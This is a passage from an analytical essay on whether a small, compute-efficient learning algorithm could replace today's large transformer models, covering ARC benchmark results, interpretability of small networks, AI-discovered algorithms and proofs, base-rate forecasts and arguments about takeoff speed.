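Another approach has the system write its solution as an explicit program. The program that solves an ARC puzzle is often short, but Levin's blind search would take far too long to find it. A trained language model can propose likely programs, run them on the examples and correct the ones that fail. One such system, SOAR, also retrains its language model on its own past searches. ARC Prize reports that it scored up to 52% on ARC-AGI-1.

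The clearest case of hand-built structure is Schema, from the company Impossible Research. Zeng, Wang and colleagues describe it in *Frontier Models with Our Harness Achieve ~99% on ARC-AGI-3 Public*. In each game, a large model decides which coloured patches are objects, writes the game's rules as a program, and checks the program's predictions against what has happened so far. It then uses the program to plan its moves. On the public games, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol scored 13% without this structure and 95% with it, with the same parameters both times.

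A few good ideas produced that very large gain, but they only work with a model that can already write good programs, so the result doesn't clearly favour the older picture of AI. The advantage also didn't last long. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports 99.9% on hidden games in a set-up that only preserved the model's earlier reasoning between moves and condensed long sessions. The score was 62.7% when plain notes replaced the preserved reasoning.

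Program-writing has also sharply raised scores in the ARC competition, in which entries must run offline on modest hardware. The 2025 winner scored 24% on ARC-AGI-2. *ARC Prize 2026* (Faisal, 2026) reports that in December 2026 four teams passed 85% and the best reached 91.25%. *No Silver Bullets for Top-Ranked ARC-AGI-2 & 3 Agents* (Frieder, 2026) describes a top-ranked system that scored 87.22% on the public leaderboard, running for twelve hours on four inexpensive graphics chips. It used a Chinese open-source model with 176 billion parameters, which Frieder shrank by deleting some of its parts and storing many of the remaining numbers in three bits each. Several copies of the model wrote and tested programs for each puzzle.

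In January 2026 Chollet and colleagues had argued that high accuracy on these puzzles was by then mostly a matter of engineering, while human-like efficiency still needed new scientific ideas. The winning scores support the claim about accuracy. Inexpensive chips can now run a system that solves most of ARC-AGI-2, but only because a company first trained a very large network. Frieder also credits the result to many separate improvements and says none was decisive, which seems closer to Hanson's slow accumulation than to Yudkowsky's one or two insights.

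### Whether small means legible

Many people assume that a small system would at least be easier to understand. The best support for this is a network that researchers have almost completely reverse-engineered. In 2023 Neel Nanda and colleagues studied a one-layer transformer with roughly 200,000 parameters that had learned to add on a clock with 113 hours, where 100 + 20 gives 7. The network turns each number into a position on a circle, using sines and cosines. It combines the two positions with a school trigonometry formula:

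cos(w(a + b)) = cos(wa) · cos(wb) − sin(wa) · sin(wb)

Here a and b are the numbers to add, and w sets how many times the numbers go round the circle. The network then scores every possible answer c by cos(w(a + b − c)), which is highest when c is correct. With one value of w, neighbouring answers score almost as well, so the network adds the scores for about five values of w. Only the correct answer scores high on all of them. Nanda and colleagues confirmed this by deleting parts of the calculation and checking that performance changed as expected.

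It took skilled researchers a lot of work to explain a network that does one kind of sum, even though mathematicians already understood the task completely, which helped the researchers recognise the trigonometry in the network. Other researchers later found that similar networks sometimes learn a different method for the same problem, so an explanation of one network may not apply to another.

HRM is over a hundred times larger, and nobody has explained it nearly as thoroughly. Rodrigues and Kang (2026), in *Dissecting Hierarchical Reasoning Models*, found that it works by gradually improving a draft answer. On Sudoku the draft is mainly in the slow module's state, but on mazes the fast module holds most of the unfinished path, so the modules' roles change with the task.

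Explaining how HRM works in more detail proved hard. Rodrigues and Kang trained simple detectors that could read from HRM's state, with about 90% accuracy, such things as whether the current draft broke a Sudoku rule. But when they erased the part of the state that a detector relied on, HRM did no worse than when they erased a random part. The information was present, but HRM did not seem to depend on it in that form. Another common tool breaks the state into thousands of candidate features. Removing the 50 ranked most important did no more harm than removing 50 at random. Better tools may still find a simple explanation, but HRM's small size did not make one easy to find.

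The worm *C. elegans* has 302 neurons, and biologists published a map of nearly all the connections between them in 1986. They can explain some reflexes, such as how the worm backs away from a touch, but they still can't predict its behaviour in general. The map shows which neurons connect, but not how strongly they affect each other. It also doesn't always show whether one neuron excites or inhibits another. In 2023 a Princeton team stimulated the worm's neurons one at a time and measured how others responded, covering more than 23,000 pairs. The signals often differed from what the wiring suggested, partly because neurons also release chemicals that act at a distance.

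An artificial network should be easier to understand than a worm, since researchers can read every number in it exactly and repeat any experiment as often as they like. The difficulty of understanding HRM is therefore more significant in one respect, because it remains even with perfect access.

As with AlphaZero, a readable learning rule doesn't make the learned contents readable. A programmer could understand TRM's learning rule, which is about thirty lines of code, in an afternoon, but couldn't tell from it what rule the network has learned for any particular puzzle. Schema is nearly the opposite, since anyone who can program can read the rules it has worked out for a game, but the large model that wrote them remains opaque.

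A small network can be harder to follow than a large one. An LLM usually works through a difficult problem in written steps, and although those steps don't always match what the network is computing, people can read them and often catch mistakes. HRM and TRM do the same work entirely in their internal numbers. Rodrigues and Kang point out that this makes such designs attractive but also removes the easiest record of how they reached an answer.

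## Whether AI systems could discover the new design

People designed all of these small systems, but AI systems now do a growing share of the research on algorithms. If language models become good enough at this research, they might invent the design that replaces them. Marblestone told Transformer that even if scaling doesn't directly produce a system that keeps learning after training, a scaled model "might invent a way" to build one, as a human researcher would. He doubts this will happen soon.

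AI systems have already found better algorithms in many fields. They have done best where a computer can check the answer, and much worse where someone has to judge which idea is worth trying.

### Small gains on existing programs

AlphaEvolve, which Google DeepMind announced in May 2025, uses a language model to improve programs by trial and error. People supply a working program and an automatic test that scores it. The model proposes changes, the test scores each new version, and the best versions become the starting points for more changes. AlphaEvolve found a way to multiply two 4 × 4 matrices of complex numbers with 48 multiplications. The best earlier method that extends to larger matrices, from 1969, needs 49. AlphaEvolve also made one routine used in training Google's Gemini models 23% faster, which cut their training time by 1%.

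TTT-Discover, which Yuksekgonul and colleagues describe in *Learning to Discover at Test Time* (2026), goes further by continuing to train the model on the one problem it is trying to solve. With an openly available OpenAI model and a few hundred dollars per problem, it wrote graphics-chip routines that ran up to twice as fast as the best earlier ones. Faster routines make large networks cheaper but don't change how the networks learn.

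The NanoGPT speedrun, a volunteer contest to train a small version of GPT-2 quickly, comes closer to research on learning itself. Entrants may change the network and the training method, but they must reach the same loss on the same eight chips. Between May 2024 and April 2026 they cut the time from about 45 minutes to under two. In 2026 METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems, let six AI models try to improve on a recent record by themselves, with up to $10,000 each for running the model and renting chips. Claude Opus 4.8 cut the training time the most, by about 1.5%. GPT-5.5 cut it by about 1%, and two older models found no improvement that METR could confirm when it repeated the measurements.

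METR estimated from interviews that people need about 16 hours, worth roughly $2,500, for each 1% improvement. On that estimate, which METR calls highly uncertain, a person was a better use of money than Opus 4.8 for any budget above about $3,300. The contest's maintainer would have accepted around 70% of the ideas from the two best models but thought most of them only adjusted settings. GPT-5.5 alone tried about 650 variants. By contrast, people invented the optimiser Muon for this contest, and developers of much larger models have since adopted it.

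METR concluded that AI agents working alone have so far had very little effect on the speedrun. That is a fair reading, but Anthropic and OpenAI have since replaced the two best models it tested. The agents also started from a program that people had been refining for nearly two years, and METR did not test people and AI working together. Researchers who use AI report much bigger benefits. Anthropic's staff estimated that one 2026 model increased their productivity about fourfold, and respondents to a METR survey reported about a twofold gain, although both reports warn against relying on such figures.

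### Long-held beliefs that AI overturned

Results in mathematics give a very different impression. In October 2026 OpenAI released AI solutions to 372 open problems. Lance Fortnow, who has worked in theoretical computer science since the 1980s, wrote in *Open No More* (2026) that if the proofs held up, the field had advanced more in a day than in the previous three decades. He also noted that the AI had solved under 10% of the problems OpenAI gave it, so it must have tried more than 3,700.

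Later that month OpenAI refuted the Exponential Time Hypothesis, which concerns a type of puzzle called 3-SAT. Each puzzle has n variables that can be true or false, and a list of conditions such as "A is true, or B is false, or C is true". The task is to find out whether any combination of values meets every condition. Trying every combination takes about 2^n steps. Better methods take 2^(cn) steps for some c below 1. In 1999 Russell Impagliazzo and Mohan Paturi introduced the hypothesis that no method could reduce c below some fixed positive number.

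According to *The Exponential Time Refutation* (2026), Fortnow's post on the blog Computational Complexity, the new algorithm takes roughly

2^(n · log log n / √(log n))

steps, leaving out constants and some smaller factors. The fraction that multiplies n shrinks towards zero as n grows, so the algorithm eventually beats 2^(cn) for every fixed c. Anthropic's *A 2^o(n) Time Algorithm for 3-SAT* (2026) gives another refutation, whose core an internal Claude model found with no human input. Computers have checked both proofs, and researchers posted simpler ones within days.

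In November OpenAI's AI found a strongly polynomial method for linear programming, the problem of getting the best result within a set of limits, such as the cheapest diet that supplies enough of every nutrient. The number of arithmetic steps the method needs depends only on how many variables and limits there are. Long-known methods also took a reasonable number of steps, but that number could grow when the figures in the problem had more digits. Huiberts, in *The poly Hirsch conjecture is solved! And strongly poly LP!*, counts finding a strongly polynomial method as one of the two big open problems in optimisation.

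OpenAI's AI also settled the other big problem by disproving the polynomial Hirsch conjecture, which said that a fairly short path along the edges joins any two corners of a many-sided shape, even in very high dimensions. In *The Polynomial Hirsch Conjecture Is False*, Kalai (2026) recalls leading open online collaborations on this conjecture in 2010 and on another problem in 2015 and 2016. OpenAI released solutions to both problems on the same day.

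These results weaken the argument that somebody would have found a compact design by now. Computational Complexity's *3SUM and APSP and ETH, Oh My!* (2026) includes a note Bill Gasarch wrote about two years earlier on why experts believed several related conjectures. One reason was that many people had failed to find faster algorithms, which he called "not mathematical evidence" but worth noting. Yet a faster 3-SAT algorithm existed throughout the decades that many able people spent looking for one.

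### Some limits are real

Sometimes, though, a search fails because nothing better exists. Multiplying two n × n matrices (grids of numbers) takes about n³ steps by the school method. By 1990 researchers had lowered the exponent from 3 to about 2.376, and by August 2026 it had only reached 2.371. OpenAI's AI lowered it to 2.25 in October. Then in November, as Gasarch reports in Computational Complexity's *Reflections on the lower bound on Matrix Mult* (2026), it proved that any procedure built from addition, subtraction, multiplication and division needs at least n^2.25/2 multiplications or divisions. Gasarch had thought 2.25 might be the best possible, but it had never occurred to him that anyone would prove it. Nobody has proved the limit for computers that work directly on bits.

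Matrix multiplication makes up most of the arithmetic in training a neural network, so this result limits one way of reducing the computation that training needs. In the same week, Anthropic and OpenAI each proved that no reasonably small circuit of additions and multiplications can compute the permanent of a matrix. Aaronson (2026), in *I've been drinking wine in my kitchen*, contrasts the permanent with the determinant, which small circuits can compute. Their one-line definitions differ only in that the determinant subtracts half of its terms, while the permanent adds them all. A short description is therefore a poor guide to how much computation something needs, as Solomonoff's and Hutter's methods had already shown.

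AI could in principle settle the question by proving that no compact design for human-level learning can exist. But such a proof would need an exact definition of the patterns that a human-level learner has to pick up, which nobody has.

### Why a better bound may be useless in practice

None of these discoveries is a learning algorithm, and the 3-SAT result is also useless on any real computer. If we use base-2 logarithms and ignore the constants, a puzzle with 2^256 variables (about 10^77) has a log log n of 8 and a √(log n) of 16, so the exponent only falls by half. The real algorithm does worse. Using OpenAI's own settings, Szeider calculated in *OpenAI's claimed refutation of ETH* that it tries every combination unless the puzzle has at least 2^131071 variables and clauses. That calculation doesn't cover Anthropic's version or the later simplifications, which might do better. The shapes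 that disprove the Hirsch conjecture are just as remote from practice. According to Huiberts, the smallest has about 10^(10^19) dimensions.

Recht (2026) thinks in *Galactus the Devourer* that complexity theory now neglects what made algorithms worth studying. In 1965 the mathematician Jack Edmonds wanted a word for an algorithm that was adequate in practice. Theorists came to judge efficiency by how the number of steps grows with the size of the problem. That growth rate is little help in predicting how an algorithm performs on problems of ordinary size, where a compact design has to work.

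The 3-SAT algorithm would not speed up the blind search for short programs either. To write that search as a 3-SAT puzzle, a programmer has to add variables for every step the program runs. A search for a 100-bit program that runs for a million steps then becomes a puzzle with more than a million variables, and solving it would take far longer than trying all 2^100 programs. Fortnow makes a similar point about finding the shortest route through a set of cities, where translating the problem into 3-SAT adds so many variables that the algorithm gives no advantage.

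The results show that AI systems can find ideas that specialists missed for decades, at least when somebody has already stated the problem exactly. They are weaker evidence about learning.

### Choosing what to try

"Find a learning algorithm that reaches human level on little compute" is a much vaguer problem than 3-SAT, but a candidate would be fairly easy to test, because an AI company could train it and see what it can do. If the design is compact, the test also takes little compute. Training GPT-6 Astra took nearly 10^27 FLOP, enough for almost a million runs of 10^21 FLOP, each small enough for a gaming card. Runs of that size are also a million times larger than the ones in which the transformer beat the LSTM only eightfold, so a good design should be less likely to go unnoticed.

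Even a million blind tries would cover only the programs of up to about 20 bits, so researchers need some sense of which ideas are promising. Early failures make this harder to judge, because a good idea with one wrong setting can look worthless. People wrongly dismissed a simple optimiser for this reason when they tried it on transformers.

The evidence for AI is weakest on this kind of judgement. In *TASTE* (2026), Baig, Joren and Benton asked models to choose the better AI safety research proposal in each of 92 pairs that experts had already judged. The best model agreed with the experts 60% of the time, compared with an estimated 77% for people. In November Sarah Wang repeated the test with three newer models. Two scored close to the 50% expected from guessing, and GPT-6.2 Astra scored below it, though it is among the best in the world at science.

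The test is too small to show much about any one model. With 92 pairs, random guessing would score between about 40% and 60% nineteen times out of twenty. The test also measures agreement with experts rather than whether a proposal would have worked, and the experts who dismissed neural networks in the 1970s would have scored well on a test like that. Still, the newer models did not do clearly better, as they should have if models' research judgement had improved as fast as their mathematics.

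Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (April 2026) found a similar divide. Progress had sped up on three of its four measures, all weighted towards programming and mathematics, where programs can check the answers. It had not sped up on WeirdML, which gives models unusual machine-learning problems and only five attempts to submit working code. Epoch AI notes that it had only about a year of earlier data for that test, so it could have missed a change.

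### The paradigm tax

An AI system that found a promising new learning algorithm would then have to become good at using it. Tom Davidson, writing for Forethought, argues that this would be unusually hard for language models and calls the difficulty a "paradigm tax".

Davidson considers the point at which an AI company would make about as much research progress with only its AIs as with only its human researchers. The AIs would probably still be much worse than people at learning from a few examples, and would make up for it with speed, numbers and knowledge, much of which would come from people. A language model can work well with transformers because it was trained on millions of tutorials, forum answers and programs that use them. A technique an AI invented last week has no such literature, so the model might fall behind human researchers on its own inventions even if it matched them on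 old methods.

The next model will not learn much about the technique from a handful of papers written by the AI, because it needs a great many examples. The company would have to generate a large and varied collection of worked examples, which takes compute, and models often learn less from machine-written text than from human text. Davidson thinks companies could overcome these problems, either by generating the examples or by finding ways for models to learn from fewer.

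He also expects training data to become harder to improve. Companies now improve it mostly by getting it from experts, such as former bankers paid to build financial models. Once AI systems are better than the experts, they will have to produce better examples than any that exist. That is slower but possible, because setting a hard problem and checking the answer is often easier than solving it.

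Davidson doubts that either problem would stop progress from speeding up. If AI would otherwise take four months to get from human level to somewhat above it, and one more month to reach superintelligence, the extra work might stretch the first stage to six months and the second to six weeks. Both stages would take about 50% longer, but the second would still be much shorter than the first. He would be surprised if data problems more than doubled the total time. Whether progress would speed up in the first place depends on the returns to software research.

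The argument works well for a long series of improvements of similar difficulty, but it is less reassuring for the step from transformers to a compact design. The tax should be highest for ideas least like anything in human writing, and a new core learning algorithm would be about as unfamiliar as an idea in AI can get. Davidson himself notes that companies may avoid promising techniques because of the tax, which would keep the search close to the transformer. One commenter suggested a more serious problem, that good research judgement in a fast-moving field may depend on learning from few examples, in which case AI would need something like the new design in order to discover it.

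Once somebody has found such a learner, the tax largely disappears, because a system that learns from a few examples can learn a new technique from a few papers. Davidson also expects an algorithm developed on digital tasks to work on others. A network trained on chess can't play Go, but AlphaZero's learning method produced networks that mastered each game, and the transformer, built for text, now handles images and sound.

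However, the learner Davidson describes needs little data but might need a lot of compute. In one of his routes, a very large network with fixed parameters becomes much better at learning from the information in its input. In another, AI generates huge amounts of practice material from a little real data. Either route could match people's ability to learn from few examples while using even more compute than today's models, so the resulting design need not be compact.

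### Whether language models can leave their own paradigm

In *Foom & Doom 1*, Byrnes predicts that LLMs will help find the next paradigm only as earlier research tools did. That prediction now looks too low, because an LLM has helped find a major proof, which search engines don't do. In November 2026, the Anthropic mathematician Levent Alpöge and Claude proved the Riemann hypothesis, which Byrnes had given as an example of a problem that money might not solve. Alpöge guided the approach, but Zvi Mowshowitz's *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) quotes him as saying that "Claude far outpaced me near the finish line".

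The idea behind the proof went undiscovered for 167 years, so the proof doesn't refute Byrnes's argument, but it doesn't look simple in hindsight. The first computer-checked version ran to 17 million lines. A 76,000-line version appeared within a week, and Michael Rubinstein confirmed it in *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis* (2026).

Marblestone's doubt is narrower and has held up better. He thinks it will be too hard for language models to "go outside" their current paradigm any time soon. Yuan Cao, who runs a company that combines language models with explicit rules, claims more strongly that LLMs alone can't produce truly new ideas. He compares them to a net that always has small holes, no matter how dense the weave.

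The 3-SAT result counts against Cao, since the algorithm contradicted what most specialists believed and so could not have come from repeating their views. It may only recombine known techniques, but so does most human research. In *Math, AI, and the Navier-Stokes Equations*, Gasarch (2026) suspects that 99% of theorems use mathematics people already knew. In May he had described two possible futures, in one of which impressive AI proofs stayed rare. On 1 September he decided not to write about the subject until AI solved a Millennium Prize Problem, and OpenAI announced a solution to one a week later.

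The lack of a comparable result so far counts against Marblestone. Nobody has reported an AI system inventing a learning algorithm that outperforms the transformer across the board, even though AI companies have a clear incentive to look for one and the strongest models to search with. They might keep such a discovery secret, but probably not for long, because rivals would notice much cheaper models. This is only modest evidence, since models good enough to overturn a famous conjecture have existed for only a few months. Mathematicians who took a few months without results as a sign that AI couldn't do their work turned out to be wrong within the year.

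Byrnes says he is not sure he cares whether people or LLMs discover the new design, because he is concerned with what happens afterwards. AI affects whether a compact design will appear at all mainly by making the search much larger. If such a design exists and researchers can recognise a promising version in a cheap experiment, AI systems will probably make the discovery happen sooner. If recognising it takes the judgement that TASTE is meant to measure, the 2026 proofs are a much weaker guide to when the discovery will happen.

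## What experts and past breakthroughs suggest about a change of design

Scott Alexander's *New Paradigms Won't Save You*, a May 2026 post on the blog Astral Codex Ten, guesses how soon a new AI design will arrive based only on how long the present one has lasted. He was answering people who think that LLMs can't reach general intelligence and conclude that general intelligence must be too far off to worry about.

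### Nine years of transformers

Alexander uses Lindy's Law, a rule of thumb that something that has lasted T years will typically last about T more. In Astral Codex Ten's *The Sigmoids Won't Save You*, he defends it as the default guess for someone who knows nothing about how a process works.

The reasoning behind the rule is short. Suppose a paradigm lasts L years in total and someone looks at it at a random moment. The fraction of its life already over, T/L, is then equally likely to be anything from 0 to 1. The paradigm has at least t years left if L is at least T + t, which means that T/L is at most T/(T + t). So

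P(at least t more years) = T / (T + t)

Transformers date from 2017, so T is 9. They have a 9/12, or 75%, chance of lasting another three years, and a 25% chance of being replaced by 2029. The first two rows of the table use Alexander's dates, and the third applies the same formula to neural networks as a whole.

| What the new design replaces | Age in 2026 | Chance within 3 years | Wait for a 25% chance | Wait for a 50% chance |
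|---|---|---|---|---|
| Transformers | 9 years | 25% | 3 years | 9 years |
| Modern deep learning | 16 years | 16% | 5 years | 16 years |
| Neural networks | about 70 years | 4% | 23 years | 70 years |

Alexander points out that three to five years is about as long as people who expect LLMs to reach general intelligence think it will take, so needing a new paradigm is no reason to relax. That seems right, but the timing depends heavily on how different the new design has to be. Byrnes wants a new core learning algorithm, which is a bigger change than the transformer was, so the first row is too optimistic for the change he has in mind.

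The formula also allows for long waits. In 1976, when the multi-layer perceptron (an early neural network with several layers) was nine years old, the formula would have given even odds of a comparable advance by 1985. But the next one on Alexander's list is modern deep learning, in 2010. The formula would have given a wait that long about a 21% chance, so the history is consistent with it.

Nobody is completely ignorant about AI, and Alexander thinks the rule probably overstates the wait, because the number of AI researchers has grown very fast and AI systems will soon add to it. But he also says that AI companies won't risk pursuing new paradigms while LLMs keep improving with scale. If so, the success of transformers delays their replacement, because much of the extra effort goes into refining them.

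More importantly, the calculation is irrelevant to whether the replacement would be compact. Alexander assumes the replacement would use the data centres that companies already have. He notes that ChatGPT came five years after the transformer mostly because developers had to scale up, which they have now done. In his view, new paradigms have mattered because they let scaling continue after the old methods stopped benefiting from it, and he expects progress to continue.

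Of the recent changes on his list, only deep learning and the transformer replaced an earlier kind of model, and developers used far more compute after both. Laplace's rule of succession, which adds one imaginary success and one imaginary failure to the record, would give the next replacement a (0 + 1)/(2 + 2), or 25%, chance of being compact. Multiplying that by Alexander's 25% chance of a replacement within three years gives about 6% for a compact one. Two cases are far too few to take this number seriously, but it shows how far below Alexander's 25% the chance of a compact replacement could be.

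An efficient design could also start out large, as the transformer's history suggests. In a comment under *Foom & Doom 1*, Ryan Greenblatt, a researcher at Redwood Research, predicts that early versions of a new paradigm will be inefficient, that people will combine them with LLMs, and that they will first become useful at enormous scale. He expects that more than a year before anyone could train a superintelligence on a gaming card, somebody will use a much bigger cluster to train a system that automates large parts of AI research. If he is right, the compact version would come late, as a refinement, and a large company would probably have the first version.

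### Would somebody have found it already?

Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher who used to lead language model alignment at OpenAI, gave the best-known argument against a sudden large gain. He argued that when something is obviously valuable, many people work on it in different ways, so most progress comes in small steps. His 2018 essay "Takeoff speeds" considered whether general intelligence might depend on some "secret sauce", but replied that this pattern "doesn't seem common historically" and that past AI applications had depended relatively little on key insights.

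Yudkowsky and Christiano (2021) later debated the essay at length. Yudkowsky argued that a design can have nearly all the necessary parts and still achieve almost nothing. He cited the Wright brothers, fission weapons, the transformer, and DeepMind's Go system AlphaGo and its protein-structure predictor AlphaFold 2. He added that nobody had launched a cryptocurrency a year before Bitcoin with 95% of its ideas and a tenth of its transactions.

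Yudkowsky and Christiano also discussed the Wright brothers in another part of their debate. Yudkowsky summarized Christiano's position as allowing that the brothers had a secret, "but only because the industry was tiny" and the invention was worth little at first. Christiano agreed that the brothers "knew a bit of stuff", but said that making something valuable generally takes knowing a lot.

None of Yudkowsky's examples is quite the precedent a compact design needs, which is a cheap breakthrough in a crowded field. AlphaGo, AlphaFold 2 and the transformer came from Google and DeepMind, which had plenty of money and chips. These cases show that a crowded field can still produce surprises, but not that the surprises will be cheap. The first aeroplane and Bitcoin cost little to develop, but few people were competing to build them. Fission weapons took a huge government programme.

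Byrnes admits that sudden breakthroughs are rare where large profits are possible. His best counterexample may be the "torpedo bat", a baseball bat that has more of its wood where the hitter usually meets the ball. It drew wide attention only in 2025, although professional baseball is rich and competitive and people could have made one decades earlier. But a somewhat better bat is very different from a thousandfold reduction in compute. He also mentions causal inference, the study of when data can show that one thing causes another. He says researchers were confused about it for decades until the computer scientist Judea Pearl and others found a simple framework.

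Nuclear chain reactions are a harder case, because nobody could have built one before physicists understood the nucleus. Byrnes responds that a missing piece of knowledge could be holding back the next paradigm too. That is possible, but the missing idea may then depend on other discoveries nobody has made yet.

The 3-SAT algorithm is in some ways better evidence for Byrnes's view than any of his own examples. But Christiano's argument applies to profitable inventions, and the algorithm has no practical use, so no company had lost money by missing it.

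How well Christiano's argument applies to compact designs depends on how many people are looking for them. AI companies spend most of their money on scaled networks, so total spending on AI greatly overstates the effort to find compact ones. But academics with few chips and researchers studying the brain's algorithm have reason to look. The argument is therefore decent evidence that a compact design would not be easy to find, but much weaker evidence that none exists.

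### How often technology jumps

The research group AI Impacts tried to measure how common sudden progress has been. Its *Discontinuous progress investigation* (2015, last substantially updated in 2020) collected 38 historical trends, such as the height of the tallest building and the speed of crossing the Atlantic, and measured each jump in years of progress at the earlier rate. For example, if a record stood at 600 units five years ago and had been rising by two units a year, a new record of 800 represents 100 years of progress in five, so it is a 95-year jump.

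A jump counted as large if it exceeded 100 years of progress, and as robust if it clearly broke a well-established trend. Twelve of the 38 trends (32%) had at least one large, robust jump. These jumps occurred at an average rate of about 0.001 per trend per year, which gives each trend about a 1% chance of one in any given decade. The researchers had picked trends that seemed likely to contain jumps, so they treat their figures as a loose upper bound for similar technologies.

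We can't infer that a compact design has a 1% chance of appearing in the next decade, because AI improves so fast that a huge gain can equal only a few years of ordinary progress. Fitting a 10²⁶ FLOP training run on a gaming card would take a 100,000-fold cut in compute. That equals five years of progress if algorithms improve tenfold a year, but well over a century at 9% a year. AI Impacts counted only jumps of at least ten years, so it would have left out a five-year jump, and it classed jumps of more than a century as large. Whether such an invention would be routine or almost unprecedented therefore depends on which estimate of past progress is right.

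A change of paradigm can also happen without a jump in performance, so someone tracking only scores could miss it. AlexNet, which started the deep learning boom, did not put image recognition more than ten years ahead of its earlier trend, although that trend covered only two years of competition results. The best chess programs did not make a jump that large between 1984 and 2018 either.

Most of the ten events behind the large, robust jumps in *Discontinuous progress in history* (Grace, 2020) were big, expensive projects, including an Egyptian pyramid, a giant steamship, two transatlantic telegraph cables and the first intercontinental missile. Nuclear weapons raised the power of explosives, weight for weight, from about twice that of TNT to about 4,500 times. Grace notes that they relied on a newly discovered physical process and needed a critical mass to work, but also that the Manhattan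 Project cost about $23 billion in 2018 dollars.

The closest precedent for a breakthrough in compact AI design is the discovery of materials that superconduct, or carry electricity without resistance, at higher temperatures. Physicists thought the accepted theory ruled out superconductivity above about 30 kelvin. In 1986 researchers found it at around that temperature in an unexpected material, a ceramic, and the next year a related ceramic superconducted above 90 kelvin. A good idea about where to look mattered more to the discovery than the size of the project.

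A rival technology can improve for years without threatening the leader, as aeroplanes did when ocean liners dominated Atlantic travel. The Wright brothers' 1903 plane was about as fast as the record-holding liners of 1909, but it couldn't fly far enough to cross an ocean. Planes kept getting faster, and the first to cross the Atlantic nonstop, in 1919, went about four times as fast as the best liner. A new learning algorithm could likewise get better at toy problems for years while LLMs beat it at everything people pay for. Christiano replies that in big industries, investors usually notice such a rival well before it overtakes the leader, as they did with solar power and digital computers.

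### What experts say is missing

Many prominent researchers think that scale alone won't be enough, but they rarely predict compact designs. According to Transformer, Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, put the odds at roughly even in a 2026 podcast that "one or two big ideas" are still missing. He also told Big Technology that known techniques had "plenty of headroom". Sutskever declared the age of scaling over in 2025, but he expects the new age of research to use big computers. LeCun said in 2025, before leaving Meta, that scaling LLMs would not be enough to reach human-level AI.

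Byrnes is the exception, guessing in June 2025 that the next paradigm would take "probably 5 to 25 years". He does not rule out 2030, since it took only five years to get from the first LLMs to GPT-4, and a compact design would not have to wait for huge data centres. Because researchers seem so far from the answer, he doubts it will take less than five years, though he adds "who knows".

In the most widely cited survey, by the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI, 2025), 76% of respondents said that "scaling up current AI approaches" was unlikely or very unlikely to produce artificial general intelligence. The news site The Decoder reports that 475 people took part, 67% of them from academia and 53% from North America.

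With a sample that size, chance alone would shift the result by only about four percentage points. The wording and the choice of people matter more. "Current AI approaches" covers more than LLMs, and respondents could disagree about when an improved approach stops being a current one. Someone who answered "unlikely" might still have given scaling a 20% or 30% chance. Academics have less access to large computers than company researchers do, which may make them more willing to believe that large computers aren't the answer. The survey was also done before AI systems settled famous open problems in mathematics, and some respondents would probably answer differently now. Even respondents who believe that scaling won't suffice may expect its replacement to need a lot of compute.

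### What the new companies are building

LeCun's company, AMI Labs, had raised over $1 billion by mid-2026 with no plans for revenue. The company builds on his Joint Embedding Predictive Architecture (JEPA). JEPA compresses what the camera records into a more abstract summary and predicts the next summary, whereas a video generator has to predict every pixel of the next frame. JEPA can therefore ignore details such as the exact movement of each leaf. At Meta, a robot using one version learned to move unfamiliar objects. LeCun wants to combine JEPA with a second system that acts and learns from the results.

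Predicting summaries could save a lot of compute, so of the well-funded projects, this one comes closest to a bet on efficiency. But the company's goal is a general model of cause and effect, and world models need a lot of data. Some start-ups pay people to film themselves cooking and doing laundry with cameras on their foreheads. The head of Odyssey, a world-model company that had raised $310 million, described today's models as "sort of GPT-2 equivalents". GPT-3 had over a hundred times as many parameters as GPT-2, so the comparison suggests a lot of scaling ahead.

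David Silver's company, Ineffable Intelligence, raised over $1 billion in April 2026 to build AI that learns from its own trial and error, without copying people. AlphaZero learned this way and needed thousands of chips, even though a computer can simulate chess perfectly. Most real tasks are much harder to simulate, so a general version could easily need more compute than an LLM.

Unreasonable Labs, Yuan Cao's company, had raised only $13.5 million. Its system adds explicit concepts to a language model, and these can change as the system works. The company says that in one early test the system designed a strong, light, flexible sheet modelled on the scales of a butterfly's wing. A reporter and an editor at Transformer each gave the same problem to Claude Opus 4.8 and got what looked to them like a similar design, though neither is an engineer. The company's small budget doesn't make its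 design compact, because the product depends on a language model that somebody else trained at great expense.

This funding shows that some investors take new paradigms seriously, but not that they expect any particular one to work. A fund can sensibly back a company with a 5% chance of success if the payoff is large enough. Founders also have to persuade investors that existing models fall short, and they know which labels attract funding. Alexandre LeBrun, the chief executive of AMI Labs, predicted in March that within six months "every company will call itself a world model to raise funding".

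Hassabis also has a commercial reason to favor scaled networks, since his company sells them. Byrnes has no product to sell and says he desperately hopes the people looking for the brain's algorithm keep failing, so money doesn't explain his forecast. But he has spent years working on brain-like AI, and people who thought that approach hopeless would have chosen another subject.

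## What a new design would do to the speed of takeoff

Byrnes thinks a new design could go from looking irrelevant to superintelligence within two years. Davidson and Houlden also get a fast takeoff, but from AI systems that speed up AI research. Alexander expects no particular change in speed, because a new design would continue from wherever LLMs stopped. Much of the disagreement is about how much work remains after someone finds a better algorithm.

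### Byrnes's case for a sudden takeoff

In *Foom & Doom 1*, Byrnes guesses that getting from a "seemingly irrelevant" new design to superintelligence would take 0 to 30 person-years of research. At the upper end, 15 people could finish in two years. A seemingly irrelevant design might win a few benchmarks and have some enthusiasts, but nobody would rely on it for serious intellectual work. By superintelligence, he means AI that figures things out much better and faster than people in nearly every field. By his account, *AI 2027*, a widely read scenario in which LLMs lead to superintelligence, has millions of person-years of research between the same two points. He doesn't rule out a single training run that passes both points in the same week.

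Byrnes's main reason for expecting a fast takeoff is the "simple(ish) core of intelligence", since he thinks little work would remain once researchers had found it. He also argues that such a design would not learn by imitation. An LLM becomes useful early because predicting human text gives it much of what people already know, but it is unclear how to get far beyond that. Byrnes expects a brain-like design to start with nothing and work its way up, as AlphaZero did. He points out that deaf children in Nicaragua who had no grammatical language to copy created one, whereas an LLM trained on no grammatical text would never produce any. Anything that could keep such a learner below superintelligence, such as an inability to handle new problems, would also have kept it from doing anything LLMs can't already do, so he thinks most of the obstacles would be gone by the time it impressed anyone.

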